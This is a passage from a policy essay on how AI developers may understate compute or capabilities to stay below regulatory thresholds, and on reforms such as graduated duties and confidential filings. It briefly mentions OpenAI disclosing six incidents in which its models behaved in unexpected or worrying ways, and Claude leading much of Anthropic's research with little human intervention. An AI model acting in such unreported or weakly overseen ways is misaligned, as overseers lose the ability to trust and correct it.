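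Threshold avoidance would produce that pattern, but secrecy about compute is also common far below any relevant threshold. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but stopped giving a figure in 2025. A simpler explanation is that the largest developers regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage.

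Customers may have more influence over what developers disclose than regulators have had so far. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for information on data, compute and other inputs. There were only four such companies, and IBM's near-perfect score raises their average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences to how much each company values transparency rather than to industry-wide incentives.

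The index covers models from the first half of 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, so the scores don't show how companies responded to California's law or to the EU's enforcement powers. Some disclosures have improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily described six previously unreported incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. OpenAI reported them under a framework it had written itself.

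### Who relies on the claims

Regulators use past models to decide where to set the next threshold, and understatement can mislead them in either direction. If developers understate compute, strong models seem to need less than they do, so a regulator may set the threshold too low and burden small companies. If developers understate capability, models above the threshold look harmless, so the regulator may raise the threshold too high. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson, who warned that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes".

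Honest figures can also mislead a regulator that counts the wrong kind of compute. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Post-training rises from about 5% of the total in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. If that is roughly right, a rule that counted only pre-training would now miss most of these companies' training compute.

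Governments also use capability claims to judge the gap between the United States and China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Suppose US officials believe the lead is nine months and agree to a six-month slowdown. If Chinese developers had understated their models' capabilities to avoid export licences and the real lead was five months, the slowdown would use up all of it. If they had exaggerated those capabilities instead, the lead would look too small to allow any slowdown.

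Qian doubts that better numbers would settle the matter. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet she found people in Washington who still thought China was catching up, and nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that many of them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Alibaba's plans for much larger models are easy to misread in this way.

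Understatement would mislead forecasters mainly when its size changes, because they care mostly about trends. If every developer always reported scores five points too low, the rate of improvement would look the same. But suppose true scores on some index rise from 100 to 110 to 120 over two years, and a new law leads developers to start understating by five points in the second year. The published scores would be 100, 110 and 115, and annual progress would appear to have halved.

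Some of the most closely watched trends rely on definitions that only the developer can apply. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. According to Scripps News, Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it turns a general instruction into a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. An outside forecaster can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from reviewers learning to intervene less.

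Buyers are in the best position because they can try a model on their own work, and developers want them to know its strengths. Their main risk comes from abilities they didn't ask for. For example, a bank that gives an AI agent access to its network would want to know about a hacking skill that the developer had ruled out after poor testing.

### Changing the thresholds

A law can use several measures at once, so that a developer who avoids one is still covered by another. China's draft does this with compute, size and rank. Casper and colleagues add that separate measures guard against error and fraud. For instance, a developer that pays another company to generate training data may not know how much compute that company used, but an auditor can check the bill.

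The main objection to adding tests is that each one also covers some low-risk models. If each of three tests wrongly covered 10% of low-risk models, and the errors were independent, together they would cover 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%, of those models. Requiring a model to meet all three tests would reduce that figure sharply, but a developer could then avoid regulation by ensuring that its model did not meet one of them.

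Regulators could also revise thresholds on a fixed schedule, which would let a compute threshold keep up with better training methods without new legislation. However, developers would know that the figures they report will help to set the next threshold. A company that truthfully reports a strong model trained with little compute gives the regulator a reason to lower the threshold, which would bring the company's next model under the rule. Fixed dates would also encourage developers to release models just before a stricter threshold takes effect.

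Duties that rise gradually would reduce the reward for ending up just below a threshold. Suppose the full set of duties costs a developer 40 units. With a single threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 and reported 9 × 10^24 would save all 40. If the cost instead rose evenly from zero at 5 × 10^24 to 40 at 1.5 × 10^25, the same false report would save only 12, which may not be worth the risk of a fine.

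Many duties don't divide so neatly, though. A company either needs an export licence or doesn't, and a partial notification is of little use. A workable version would have a few steps, such as basic documentation first, outside tests next and strict security last, and each step would be a smaller threshold. Developers below the old line would also take on some duties for the first time. With a smooth scale, investigators would lose a useful clue, because developers would have no particular point to cluster below.

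The remaining proposal is to separate what a developer tells regulators from what it tells customers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide what to disclose by asking who will use it and for which decision. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a client of Allison-Hope's that publishes recommendations on disclosure.) A confidential report to a regulator could include training compute, unpublished test scores and details of unreleased versions, none of which a company wants its rivals to see. The EU's notification procedure already works partly this way.

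In the example with ten models, separate reporting would end the confusion about what a developer's silence means. The duty would depend on the confidential report, so the developer of model 10 would gain nothing by hiding the model's strength from buyers. The regulator could also use Milgrom's argument in reverse and treat any model without good evidence of weakness as above the threshold, which would give developers of weaker models a reason to supply that evidence. Separate reporting would do more than the other changes to remove the motive for public understatement, but only if the regulator could detect a false or incomplete report.

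The objection to confidential filings is that the public would have to trust an office it can't observe. Journalists and rival researchers found most of the discrepancies in the six cases by working from published documents. If developers moved their most informative figures into confidential filings, those outsiders would have less to compare, and the EU unit with the power to read the filings is small. Regulators could partly address this by publishing the figures after a delay, perhaps a year, when they would be less useful to competitors but outsiders could still use them to check the developer's launch claims.
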